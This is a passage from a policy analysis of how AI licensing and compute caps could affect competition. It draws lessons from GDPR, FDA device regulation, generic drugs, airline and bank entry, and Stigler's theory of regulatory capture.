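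Ball also proposes that lawmakers might later judge the private bodies by results, such as how many harmful incidents involve the developers they certify. There would soon be enough cases of fraud and hacking to compare the bodies this way. But the catastrophes that licensing is supposed to prevent are rare, so a careless auditor could go many years with the same perfect record as a careful one.

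## How licensing affected competition in other industries

Economists can estimate how a rule affects competition when a government introduces it on a known date or changes it for only some products. The best studies cover websites, phone apps and medical devices, and studies of medicines, airlines and banking also provide useful evidence. The results differ widely, partly because some governments set a standard that any firm could try to meet, while others decided how many firms there should be.

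### Europe's data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018. Firms that handle Europeans' personal data must have a legal basis, such as consent, and must keep the data secure. Fines can reach 4% of worldwide revenue. Firms don't need a licence to handle the data, so the GDPR is an example of how compliance costs and legal risk affect competition without a wait for approval.

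Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the outside suppliers that websites use for advertising, visitor statistics, hosting and similar services. They scanned the home pages of 27,303 popular websites 14 times between May and December 2018, using a connection that appeared to come from France, and recorded which suppliers each page contacted. A week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, the average number of suppliers per site had fallen by 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4. The index of market concentration had risen by 17%, from 146 to 171, because sites mostly dropped smaller suppliers. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival, and then dropped one, kept Google 98.9% of the time.

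Concentration rose by similar amounts at websites with and without tools for requesting consent, so the websites' choices probably drove the change more than their visitors' choices. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may favor a big supplier because it offers a better product or looks legally safer. Buyers of AI could reason the same way. A hospital that fears liability for its supplier's mistakes may choose the best-known developer, even if the law exempts small developers from every duty.

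By the end of 2018, both the number of suppliers and the overall index had returned to their starting levels. The largest exception was advertising, which regulators had criticised most. It was 25% more concentrated after a week and still 6% more concentrated in December. European regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have learned that they could return to small suppliers without being punished. A licensing law that was seriously enforced from the first day could have a more lasting effect.

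The study has no comparison group, because many websites outside Europe changed their practices too, and it has only one scan from before the law. Supplier use had been growing by about 6% a year, so the December figures mix the law's effect with ordinary growth. The first drop is much harder to attribute to anything but the law, because three-quarters of it came within days of the deadline. Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that concentration increased (*European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*). Neither result is much evidence about prices, which Johnson and colleagues could not observe.

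App makers seem to have suffered more. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps had been leaving the store each quarter, but 600,000 left in the quarter when the GDPR took effect. By the end of 2018 the store had about a third fewer apps than a year earlier. But the apps that left accounted for only about 3% of usage, so their departure can have done little to concentrate the market.

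The fall in new apps matters more. Their number dropped by 47%, and the number that went on to reach 100,000 installations dropped by 40%. If developers could have predicted which apps would succeed, they would have abandoned only the weak ones, and the second decline would have been close to zero. The missing apps apparently included future successes at almost the same rate as failures. A licence for AI tools could do similar damage, which would be hard to see because products that are never launched leave no usage data.

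Researchers dispute how much of this the law caused. Janßen and colleagues looked for a comparison group in six countries outside the EU, including India and Japan. Between 38% and 50% of apps from those countries left within a year, compared with 42% of apps from EU developers. Either the law affected developers almost everywhere, as Janßen and colleagues believe, or something else caused apps to leave. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that the exit figures were probably too high because the paper had no control condition and left out a key variable.

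Of the apps operating just before the law took effect, 29.7% of those that requested sensitive data left within a quarter, compared with 15.6% of those that did not. One would expect a privacy law to produce this gap. But 15.6% is about four times the usual rate, and the law should have affected these apps least, so some of the exits probably had another cause. The evidence on entry is stronger. New apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, which Google's own policies cannot explain. And in a survey of 650 German developers, one in eleven reported having finished an app and then decided not to launch it.

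### Medical devices

Medical device regulation is closer to the AI proposals, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorize many devices before anyone can sell them. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. The maker of a Class I device generally only has to register its factory. A Class II device usually needs clearance, which the maker gets by showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Class III devices generally need full approval, supported by clinical evidence.

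*Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) found that the first company to seek approval for a new kind of device spent 7.2 months, or 34%, longer in the approval process than the companies that followed. A rough calculation put the cost of that delay at 7% or more of the total cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. According to an earlier version of the paper, the data cover approvals from 1977 to 2007, and the comparison group is the first follower in each category.

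The novelty of the technology explained little of the delay in approval, and clear instructions from the FDA seem to have mattered more. After the agency published guidance on nine devices, approval times for later entrants fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*. Nine devices is a small sample, though, and the FDA may publish guidance once it understands a product, in which case approvals would have sped up anyway.

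Stern's results complicate the argument that licensing protects incumbents. If the leading AI developers apply first, they go through longer reviews while the regulator learns to assess their models. Newcomers with similar models would then be approved faster, but only if the regulator publishes what it has learned. A newcomer with an unusual product would still face the longer wait of a first applicant.

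*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) studied the effects of the FDA moving whole types of medical device into a lower regulatory class. The main analysis compares each type that moved with similar types that did not, before and after the change. Its design is the strongest of the studies here because the groups had followed similar trends beforehand and the results held up with other comparison groups.

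The FDA moved twelve types of medical device from Class III to the less strictly regulated Class II on its own initiative. The number of new firms entering rose by 600%, but from only 0.1 firms a year for each type, so each type gained roughly one extra firm every 20 months. Companies with the least experience of FDA approval increased their submissions of new devices by about 850%, and the most experienced by about 50%. This difference is more informative than the rise in entry, and is good evidence that a demanding approval process favours firms that already know how to get through it. The prices of medical procedures using these devices did not fall.

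When devices moved from Class II to Class I, the number of new firms filing patents rose by 72%, and the prices of procedures using the devices fell by 32%. The price result is fragile because it covers only 15 device types and depends on how they were matched to medical procedures. A language model did the matching, and when human experts did it instead, the fall was about 13%. The direction of the effects is more trustworthy than their size, because the estimates have also changed between versions. A draft of *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) reported a tenfold increase in new firms for the first group, a 200% increase for the second and a 25% fall in prices.

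Lighter rules did not clearly make the devices more dangerous. After moves from Class III to Class II, serious incidents showed no statistically significant change, although hospitalisations may have risen. After moves from Class II to Class I, hospitalisations fell by 61% to 71%. Rogers attributes much of this fall to lawsuits, because manufacturers lost Class II clearance, which had protected them from many claims. Safety improved less among small firms, which can escape large damages through bankruptcy.

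The FDA chose these devices because it judged their risks manageable, so the results don't apply to a device picked at random, let alone to a new technology. Rogers estimates that moving a device type from Class III to Class II makes it less safe unless it has been on the market for about 30 years. For a move from Class II to Class I, the threshold is about 63 years.

### Generic drugs and heart stents

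An approval system can also be redesigned to let more firms in. Before 1984, a US company that wanted to sell a copy of a drug whose patent had expired often had to run its own clinical trials. That year, the Hatch–Waxman Act created a shorter process in which the company shows that its copy has the same active ingredient and reaches the bloodstream to the same extent, and relies on the original drug's trials for the rest. The Congressional Budget Office reported in 1998 that nearly all top-selling drugs with expired patents had generic competitors, up from 35% in 1983. Generic drugs' share of prescriptions rose from 19% in 1984 to 43% in 1996.

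These before-and-after figures may also reflect other changes in the same years. States made it easier for pharmacists to substitute generic drugs, and insurers encouraged them to do so. The act also lengthened some patents on original drugs, which delayed competition. Even so, generic competition probably could not have spread so far if every maker of a copy had needed its own trials.

AI regulators could borrow the idea for some products. A company that runs an approved open-weight model without altering it could rely on the original developer's safety case for the model and would have to write only the part about its own use. A company that modifies the model would need some new tests. One that trains a model from scratch could reuse very little, because two models with similar designs and data can still behave differently.

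Approval can also help buyers judge a product. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2015) compared the use of coronary stents, the small mesh tubes that hold arteries open, in the United States and the EU, which required less testing of medical devices. Patterns of use suggested that the stricter US tests gave doctors valuable information. In the paper's economic model, US requirements were indistinguishable from the ideal level, and Europe would have gained from more testing, even though tests raise the cost of entry and delay new products.

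This is the best evidence here that certification can justify its cost by building confidence. It doesn't show that certification brought in more firms. The conclusion about the ideal level also depends on Grennan and Town's model, and on a product whose failures doctors can recognise and count. An AI test that predicted real-world harm poorly would raise costs without giving buyers much useful information.

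### Limiting numbers or setting a standard

The Civil Aeronautics Board controlled entry to US airline routes from 1938 and limited the number of carriers. An airline had to persuade the board that the public needed its service, and existing carriers could object that a route already had enough flights. The Alpena News opinion column *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) cites the board as a warning for AI because in 40 years it never approved a new trunk carrier (a large airline that flew the main routes between cities). A Senate inquiry in the 1970s counted 79 applications to enter the industry between 1950 and 1974, none of which the board granted.

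Flights within a single state provide a comparison, because the board did not control them but federal safety rules still applied. In a 1965 article in the *Yale Law Journal*, Michael Levine compared two routes of similar length. Pacific Southwest Airlines, which flew only within California, charged $11.43 between Los Angeles and San Francisco. The cheapest fare between Boston and Washington, where only airlines approved by the board flew, was $24.65. One pair of routes is limited evidence, and because the board also regulated fares, the comparison can't isolate the effect of keeping airlines out. But safety certification did not prevent a new airline with low fares from operating. Congress began to remove the limits on entry in 1978 and kept the safety rules. Many new airlines then started flying, although a lot of them soon failed or merged.

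None of the main AI proposals sets a maximum number of developers. Like most everyday licensing schemes, they would admit anyone who meets a standard. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, has called the idea a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that license drivers, and warned of long queues for testing. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, replied that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though restaurants must follow many safety rules. But a restaurant is cheap to open and serves mostly local customers, so the example is weak evidence about competition among developers whose models cost $1 billion to train.

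Sacks's point about queues is harder to answer. If an agency has enough staff to review only ten models a year, it can issue at most ten licences a year, even if the law sets no limit. It must then choose whom to review first, and a rule that began as a standard starts to resemble the airline board's. A vague standard can have the same effect, because officials can keep asking for more evidence from applicants they would rather not admit. A deadline for decisions, published criteria and a right of appeal would make it harder to restrict entry in these ways.

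Bank charters, the licences that new banks need, show how hard it can be to tell why new firms stop entering an industry. US regulators set no quota on charters but judge whether a proposed bank has enough capital, competent managers and a sound business plan. More than 100 new banks opened each year before the 2008 financial crisis, and almost none did after 2010. Regulation became stricter in between. In 2009, for example, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation extended its period of closer supervision for new banks from three years to seven.

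Much of the fall in new banks probably had a cause other than regulation, even though the timing suggests regulation was responsible. In 2014, Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich, economists at the Federal Reserve, estimated a model of bank entry using data from 1976 to 2013. They concluded that at least 75% of the decline would have happened without any change in regulation, because a weak economy and very low interest rates had made new banks unprofitable. Banks earn much of their income from the gap between what they charge borrowers and what they pay depositors, and that gap narrows when rates approach zero.

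This study's weakness is that the stricter rules and the unusually low interest rates arrived together. Adams and Gramlich had to estimate the effect of low rates from earlier decades, when rates had never stayed so low for so long. Rates rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, yet fewer than ten new banks opened in 2023 and again in 2024, which counts against a simple version of their conclusion. Anyone studying an AI licence would have the same difficulty separating the effects if it began just as investors were losing interest in start-ups.

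### Which cases resemble AI

No single industry matches AI on costs, speed and possible harm, and narrow tools differ from leading general models.

| Case | Cost of the rule relative to the product | Speed of change | Who could be harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites' suppliers and apps | Low for large firms, high for very small ones | Months | People whose data firms misuse |
| Class II and III devices | Most of the total cost | Years to decades | Patients |
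| Generic drugs | Moderate, after the 1984 reform | Decades | Patients |
| Airlines before 1978 | No price bought entry as a trunk carrier | Years | Passengers and people on the ground |
| Banks | High, mainly through capital requirements | Years | Depositors and the wider economy |
| Narrow AI tools | Low on published estimates, high if regulators demand much more | Months | Usually users, sometimes many others |
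| Leading general models | Low | Months | Potentially whole societies |

Medical device costs are a better guide to the cost of licensing narrow AI tools under a demanding regulator than to the cost of licensing leading models. In a survey of 204 mostly young companies that Rogers cites, FDA-related work cost an average of $24 million for a Class II device and $75 million for a Class III device. Developing a Class II device cost about $31 million in total, so regulation accounted for most of it. These figures are self-reported and may be too high. Still, the Class II figures are close to the earlier example of a $5 million tool with a $20 million compliance cost, in which only eight of 20 firms survived. For a model that costs $1 billion to train, even the Class III figure would add just 7.5% to the cost.

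Delay harms AI developers more than medical device makers because AI moves faster. Device makers do lose patent time while they wait for approval. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* describes a 2026 economic model in which three extra years of protection for Class III devices would raise development effort aimed at the EU market by about 13%. But an AI developer depends more on being ahead of its rivals than on patents, and no law can restore a lost lead. The extra 7.2 months that Stern's pioneers waited could take up most of the period in which a new model is competitive. In this respect AI is more like the market for suppliers to websites, where customers changed their behaviour within days and many changed it back within months.

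The device studies are only a limited guide to AI, because the possible harm is so large. Rogers's finding that lawsuits can replace some regulation depends on courts being able to collect damages, and a catastrophe could cost far more than any developer owns. Banking is a better comparison here, because one bank's failure can hurt people who never dealt with it. Regulators therefore make banks hold capital before they open, which deliberately keeps out some newcomers. Requiring AI developers to carry insurance against catastrophic harm would also keep out some newcomers, and the richest companies could comply most easily.

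## Limits on computing power

A compute threshold and a compute cap can be set at the same number but affect competition differently. A threshold raises costs for the largest developers but lets them keep training. A cap prevents them from extending their lead through larger training runs, even if they are willing to pay for them, and gives rivals a fixed level to aim for.

### When a threshold misses the leaders

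A threshold works as intended only if the leading developers use more computation than everyone else. That is no longer certain for the 10^26 FLOP threshold in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published data on the company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that set new performance records. Kaplan attributes this to fast progress in algorithms, the methods for designing and training models.

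A newcomer with less efficient methods could cross the same computing threshold with a weaker model. One critic, replying to the LessWrong post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, cited Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3 as likely cases of developers using a lot of computing power to make up for inefficient methods. A start-up in that position would have to file the FRONTIER Act's basic reports, while a more efficient leader could avoid them for most of its models.

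Anthropic wants the threshold lowered to 10^25 operations, combined with the revenue and spending tests that exempt small companies. Without those tests, a lower threshold would cover many smaller developers. Even at 10^26, the research institute Epoch AI projects that the number of notable models above the threshold will rise from 10 by 2026 to more than 200 by 2030, according to a copy of its report on Longterm Wiki. The Claude data suggest that the number may grow more slowly, since developers can now get the same results with less computation.

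### The cost of reaching a cap

A fixed limit on computing power becomes cheaper to reach as the price of computing falls. Under Aguirre's proposed cap of 10^27 FLOP, the largest legal training run costs $1.4 billion at $2 an hour for an H100. If the price of computing halves four times, the same run costs about $87 million. *Keep the Future Human* cites a study in which the cost of a given level of computing performance fell by about 30% a year. At that rate, four halvings would take almost eight years.

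Newer chips lower the starting price. *Keep the Future Human* puts a hundred of Nvidia's B200 chips at about $5 million, or $50,000 each. At that price, a chip that runs continuously for four years costs $1.43 an hour. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, chips are about half the cost of training and the rest is other hardware and energy, so the full cost is about $2.85 an hour. The B200's peak speed is about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% of that speed, a training run at the cap takes 309 million chip-hours and costs $880 million. Using less precise 8-bit arithmetic would roughly halve that cost. Renting the chips would raise it, because the owner has to cover idle hours and make a profit.

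Without a cap, newcomers have to chase a moving target. Epoch AI found that spending on the largest training runs was growing 2.4-fold a year. Starting both cases at $880 million gives:

| Years from now | Run at a fixed cap of 10^27 FLOP | Largest run if spending keeps growing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $880 million | $880 million |
| 2 | $430 million | $5.1 billion |
| 4 | $210 million | $29 billion |

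The last column only extends a past trend, and the Claude data suggest that leaders may not need runs that large. The cap could still matter if the trend slowed. If the leaders' spending stayed at $880 million for four years, it would buy about four times the computation that the cap allows.

### What rivals could match

Effective compute, which is a model's training computation multiplied by the efficiency of its developer's methods, helps show which advantages a cap removes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty whose parties would ban large training runs worldwide. It was written by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to stop the race to superintelligence. To estimate how quickly methods improve, they cite research showing that the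 computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year.

Suppose a newcomer can afford a training run only a fifth as large as the leader's, and its methods are a year behind, which makes its compute a third as effective. The leader then has 3 × 5 = 15 times as much effective compute. If a cap limits both to a run of the same size, and the newcomer can afford it, the leader's advantage falls to a factor of three, all of it from better methods.

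In some products, customers might hardly notice a threefold gap. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) compares "meek" models, whose training budgets stay constant, with models whose budgets grow exponentially. On measures with an upper limit, such as many benchmark scores, the two groups eventually converge because both approach that limit. The result depends on the limit, so it may fit some uses better than others. A hospital may be satisfied once a tool reads scans almost perfectly, but a bank looking for flaws in its software wants the system that finds the flaws other systems miss.

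*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) found that 10 of 12 developers improved most in the skills where they trailed the best model. Chance could explain part of this, since a developer that did unusually badly at one skill would probably do better next time anyway. The study also covers only companies that already had models to rank, so it is better evidence of competition among existing developers than of new companies entering the market.

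The market has become less concentrated without any cap on computing power. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), the concentration index for AI model services falls by 54% in three years, from 4,558 in early 2023 to about 2,090, while OpenAI's share drops from 65% to 34%. The paper calls the new level moderate, but it is still above 1,800, the threshold for a highly concentrated market in the 2023 merger guidelines. Training costs rose sharply over the same period but didn't prevent all entry. Anyone who later credits a cap with reducing concentration will have to show that the index fell faster than it did before the cap.

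### What incumbents would keep

Computing power for research is probably the largest advantage that Aguirre's cap would leave large developers. Under the rules in Keep the Future Human's *Compute accounting technical details*, a training run doesn't count towards the limit if people judge the resulting model and discard it. A leading developer with a million B200 chips could finish a run at the cap in 13 days, so it could train 28 such models in a year and release the best one. A newcomer with 50,000 chips would need more than eight months to train one.

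Developers find better methods by running experiments. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that better algorithms account for 60% to 80% of AI progress, and lists computing for experiments among the inputs. Leading developers have plenty of computing power. Epoch AI's *frontier labs dont use most ai compute* estimates that OpenAI alone used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. A company that could no longer use its chips for a bigger training run would probably use them for more experiments, so a cap on training runs could even widen the leaders' advantage in methods.

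Some methods also show their value only in large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a technique that improves efficiency by 10% in a run of 10^20 FLOP and fourfold in a run of 10^25. A newcomer that can run only small trials might reject the technique, while an incumbent that has already trained near the cap knows it works. Incumbents would also keep staff who remember which methods failed, customers whose payments fund the next model, and records of what those customers ask for.

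A binding cap would stop rich latecomers from using more computing power to compensate for weaker methods. xAI, founded in 2023, quickly built enormous computing clusters, and if the critic on LessWrong is right about Grok 3, this made up for methods that were behind the leaders'. The cap would help newcomers with good methods but little money. However, some of the leaders' most serious rivals have been newcomers with money and weaker methods, so the overall effect on competition could go either way.

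### Models that already exist

No released model is publicly known to have used more training compute than Aguirre's limit of 10^27 FLOP. In July 2026 Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about half that limit. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) notes that developers often keep these figures secret, so an undisclosed run could be larger.

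Anthropic's statement covers only "most" of its models, and the largest ones may be the exceptions. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd takes Claude Mythos's roughly five times higher price as a sign that the model is about five times bigger. Commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that Anthropic's next big model will take about 1.5 × 10^27. Nesov had previously expected 6 × 10^27 for that next model, so these guesses could easily be off severalfold.

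If a 10^27 cap took effect now, probably nobody would have to withdraw a model, but the cap wouldn't do much to help rivals catch up. Kaplan thinks a developer may be able to stay among the leaders without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in one run (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). At the B200 prices above, such a run costs about $88 million. Many companies could raise that much, which suggests that they are held back by a lack of methods and the research behind them, which a cap on training runs wouldn't provide.

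Developers could reach the cap sooner because Aguirre's count includes the training of any model that a new one learned from. Suppose a new model takes 4 × 10^26 FLOP and learns partly from two older models that took 3 × 10^26 and 5 × 10^26. The total of 1.2 × 10^27 is over the limit. Incumbents that train each model on the outputs of the last would use up their allowance this way, as would a newcomer whose model learned from a leader's. The count stops wherever a human has significantly changed the material, and developers would have good reason to argue about which changes are significant.

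If existing models exceed a cap, a government has to withdraw or exempt them. Withdrawal puts everyone under the same limit and has a precedent in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the naval powers to scrap dozens of warships. But customers would lose products they rely on, and nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Aguirre's appendixes start with a pause only on new training runs, but the top risk tier then forbids releasing any model over the limit.

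An exemption gives the model's owner a product that nobody else may build. How long the advantage lasts depends on how far the model exceeds the cap and how quickly methods improve. If training efficiency triples each year, a model trained with three times the permitted computation stays ahead for one year, and a model trained with ten times as much stays ahead for about two.

The MIRI treaty would create a much longer advantage. It bans new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap, but leaves existing models in use. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already passed that limit by mid-2025. A run at the limit costs $1.4 million on H100s, so almost any start-up could afford one. But a model as large as Nesov guesses Fable 5 to be would have used 300 times as much training computation as the treaty allows a newcomer. Even if training became three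 times as efficient every year, newcomers would need more than five years to match it, and the treaty also restricts the research that produces such gains. Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last for decades if necessary.

Open-weight models would limit the damage to competition. The treaty lets anyone train an existing model further using up to 10^23 FLOP, which costs about $140,000. Newcomers could therefore compete by adapting the best open models, but the owners of closed models would keep whatever lead they had when the treaty took effect. Scher and colleagues accept a risk of abuse because they expect something worse without a treaty, namely a superintelligence that kills everyone or, if someone controls it, gives unrivalled power to perhaps one to ten people. Readers who find both outcomes unlikely will object to giving today's companies a permanent lead.

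### Quotas and exemptions

Aguirre's cap applies to each model, so a company can train as many models at the limit as it can afford. A limit on the total computing power each company uses for training in a year would also restrict experiments, and would do much more to narrow the gap between leaders and rivals. But it would slow the most productive research teams, and regulators would have to stop companies from splitting up to get a second allowance.

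A government could instead cap the industry's total use of computing power and divide it into quotas that developers can trade. If it allocates them according to past use, incumbents get quotas for free, while newcomers have to buy them. Suppose the right to use 10^27 FLOP trades at $500 million. A newcomer then pays $1.38 billion for the largest legal run, including the quota, and an incumbent with an inherited quota pays $880 million. In theory the incumbent gives up $500 million by not selling its quota, but it doesn't have to raise that money from investors, and it may prefer not to sell to a rival at any price.

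Computing quotas could become concentrated among a few established companies, as airport slots did in the United States. The government gave most of the take-off and landing slots at four crowded airports to the airlines that already used them, and in 1986 it began to let airlines buy and sell them. Ten years later the General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, found that a few established airlines controlled more of the slots than before. A government could reduce this risk by auctioning computing quotas, limiting how many one company may hold and reserving some for newcomers.

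Exemptions for particular uses need just as much care. The technical body in the MIRI treaty could allow larger runs for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving cars, unless the United States or China objected. Such an exemption could open a market to small specialists, or give it to whichever company asked first. The treaty also requires written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors for any run above 10^22 FLOP, and permits only techniques on an approved list. A run of that size costs about $14,000. In effect, small developers would need a licence from both governments, and the delay and paperwork would matter far more to them than the cap.

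### Limits on running models

Aguirre's second cap, on running speed, could affect competition more than the first. Keep the Future Human equates 10^18 FLOP per second with roughly 1,000 H100s, so the cap of 10^20 FLOP per second corresponds to about 100,000 H100s. The appendix approximates the running speed of a model in steady use by the speed of the whole cluster running it. Under that approximation, the cap limits how many customers one model can serve. If each chip could handle 100 customers at a time, the model could serve 10 million at once, and any additional customers would have to go elsewhere.

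A cap on each model's total computing power would spread the market among more models, though not necessarily among more companies, because a leader could sell several slightly different models. The cap would hardly affect market shares if regulators measured each customer's conversation separately, because it would then limit only how much computing a system could devote to a single problem. FLOP per second is a rough measure of what chips can do for customers. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 index that also includes memory and communication between chips. Two companies at the same legal limit could therefore serve different numbers of people, and the one with better chips would have the advantage.

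### A cap that falls over time

A fixed cap on computation becomes a weaker safety measure as algorithms improve, because the same computation can then produce more capable systems. Under Aguirre's Appendix B, an international agency could lower the cap to compensate, or raise it if that seemed safe. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, the agency would have to cut the cap by two-thirds annually to hold capability steady. With computing also getting 30% cheaper each year, the cost of the largest legal run would fall from $880 million to about $11 million in three years.

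Almost any serious start-up could then afford to train at the limit, but only those with the latest methods would gain much. A newcomer whose methods were a year behind would get a third of the leader's effective compute from the same run, and could not make up the difference by buying more computing power. It would also compete with models trained before each cut in the limit. If those models stayed on the market, they would match the best a developer could build under the lower limit with the newest methods, and outperform anything it could build with last year's methods.

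Progress in algorithms is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. An agency that lowered the cap on a fixed schedule would fall behind after a discovery like that. If it waited for evidence instead, it would depend on the leading developers, who know best how efficient their methods are and have a stake in where the cap is set. Sudden cuts would hurt newcomers most. A start-up might spend a year raising money for a training run that became illegal before it could begin, while an incumbent had already trained its model under the old limit.

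### Whether a ceiling would disperse the industry

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued in detail that a ceiling on training scale could bring in more competitors. The ceiling was technical, not legal. Developers seemed to be running out of good text for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. If larger pretraining runs stopped helping, Caputo argued, rivals would soon catch up with the leaders, who would buy fewer chips and leave more for others. Researchers would quit to start their own companies, and investors would spread their money over many of them.

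That ceiling has not appeared. Radar Digital reports that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates that OpenAI's main measure of pretraining improved four to ten times faster in 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. So the argument remains untested, and the fall in concentration since 2023 had another cause.

A legal cap on training would also affect leading companies differently from a technical limit. In Caputo's account, they give up chips because more training no longer improves their models. If the law limits training runs, the chips remain useful for experiments and for serving customers, so the companies have less reason to give them up. Caputo expected them to look for new ways to benefit from scale in any case, such as letting a model compute for longer before it answers.

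Developers have found at least one way to make models more capable without better pretraining: reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI's o3 did almost exactly as well in pretraining as the older GPT-4o, but scored 149 against 127 on Anthropic's combined index of capability tests, according to 机器之心. GPT-4.5 did better than o3 in pretraining but scored only 137. A cap on pretraining alone would therefore stop GPT-4.5 and allow the more capable o3. It would also favour companies that can build practice tasks at scale, and Anthropic already runs thousands of sets of them. The limits proposed by Aguirre and by Scher and colleagues largely avoid this problem because they count every stage of training.

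*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) predicts that the largest cloud companies will stay ahead even if newcomers can train models by linking scattered data centres, because those companies can quickly adopt any improvement in such methods themselves.

Caputo sees a drawback to dispersal as well as benefits, because many developers are harder to oversee than a few. Under The Future Society's assumptions, testing a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would take one person about 27 months. Testing ten such models in a year would take 22 people, and testing the 200 in Epoch AI's projection would take 444. Caputo suggests that regulators could assess similar models as a group and follow the main lines of research instead of every company. That would save a lot of work but could miss a small company with an unusual method. Caputo also warns against creating artificial bottlenecks to make oversight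 easier, since they could concentrate the industry and invite regulatory capture.

Monitoring chips instead of companies would avoid some of this work, because only a few firms make the most advanced chips. Monitoring gets harder as powerful models need fewer chips. backslashN worries that after Anthropic's disclosure, clusters too small for anyone to monitor may soon be able to train dangerous models. The MIRI treaty leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and at 40% of their peak speed these would need about 500 years to perform 10^26 operations. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold each year, then five years from now these clusters could reach the same capability in about two years.

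## Industry influence over the rules

Leading developers lobby over the details that determine whether a licence shuts out newcomers, such as where the exemptions start and who writes the tests. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers the rules or regulators that govern it towards its own interests and away from the public's. An industry can use its influence to get strict rules that keep rivals out, which is what critics of AI licensing usually have in mind, or to get weak rules or none. If the leading companies wanted weak rules or none, defeating a licence would give them what they wanted.

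### Why an industry might want regulation

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the University of Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. An industry may want cash from the government, control over the entry of new rivals, action against substitutes for its products, or help in fixing prices. Stigler thought control of entry was often worth more than cash, because a subsidy would attract new firms that would take a share of it. For example, US quotas on imported oil cost the public about $5 billion a year. Refiners would have been equally satisfied with $2.5 billion in cash if they had not had to share it with every new refinery.

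AI developers face a similar choice between cheap public computing, which would attract new competitors, and a licence, which could keep some of them out. Suppressing substitutes could benefit developers even more. Stigler gives the example of butter producers who want to suppress margarine. The closest equivalent in AI is the open-weight model, which customers can often run without paying its developer. A licence that required safeguards nobody could remove would take open-weight models off the market, even if applying for it cost little. Price-fixing matters less here, although an antitrust waiver for developers who agree to slow down might make it easier.

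Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that every state set for trucks in the early 1930s, when American railways were losing short-distance freight to them. If interest groups set those limits, states should have allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them and where railway journeys were long, since trucks took little long-distance traffic. Better roads should also have led to higher limits. Data from 48 states fitted all three predictions, and the three factors together accounted for about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway.

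In this case the railways influenced the rules for another industry. Ball thinks the same could happen in AI, because schools, hospitals, lawyers and media companies stand to lose from AI and could press a central regulator for strict rules. Narrow tools for medicine or law would be the obvious targets. The leading developers could afford to fight such rules, but a small company making such tools probably couldn't.

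Stigler also described limits on what big firms can get from government, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. When the government divided up the oil quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries got the equivalent of 11.4% of their daily oil use, and the largest got 3.8%. He thought this was typical of industries with many firms, a description that fits AI toolmakers better than the leading developers. Europe's simplified paperwork for small companies is consistent with his account.

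Later economists have softened Stigler's theory. A retrospective in ProMarket, a publication on competition and regulation, lists overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman argues that a rule can do good on balance and still favour large firms. His examples are the US tests for new drugs and the bank rules that followed the 2008 crisis. The bank example is weaker, because low interest rates were also hurting small banks at the time.

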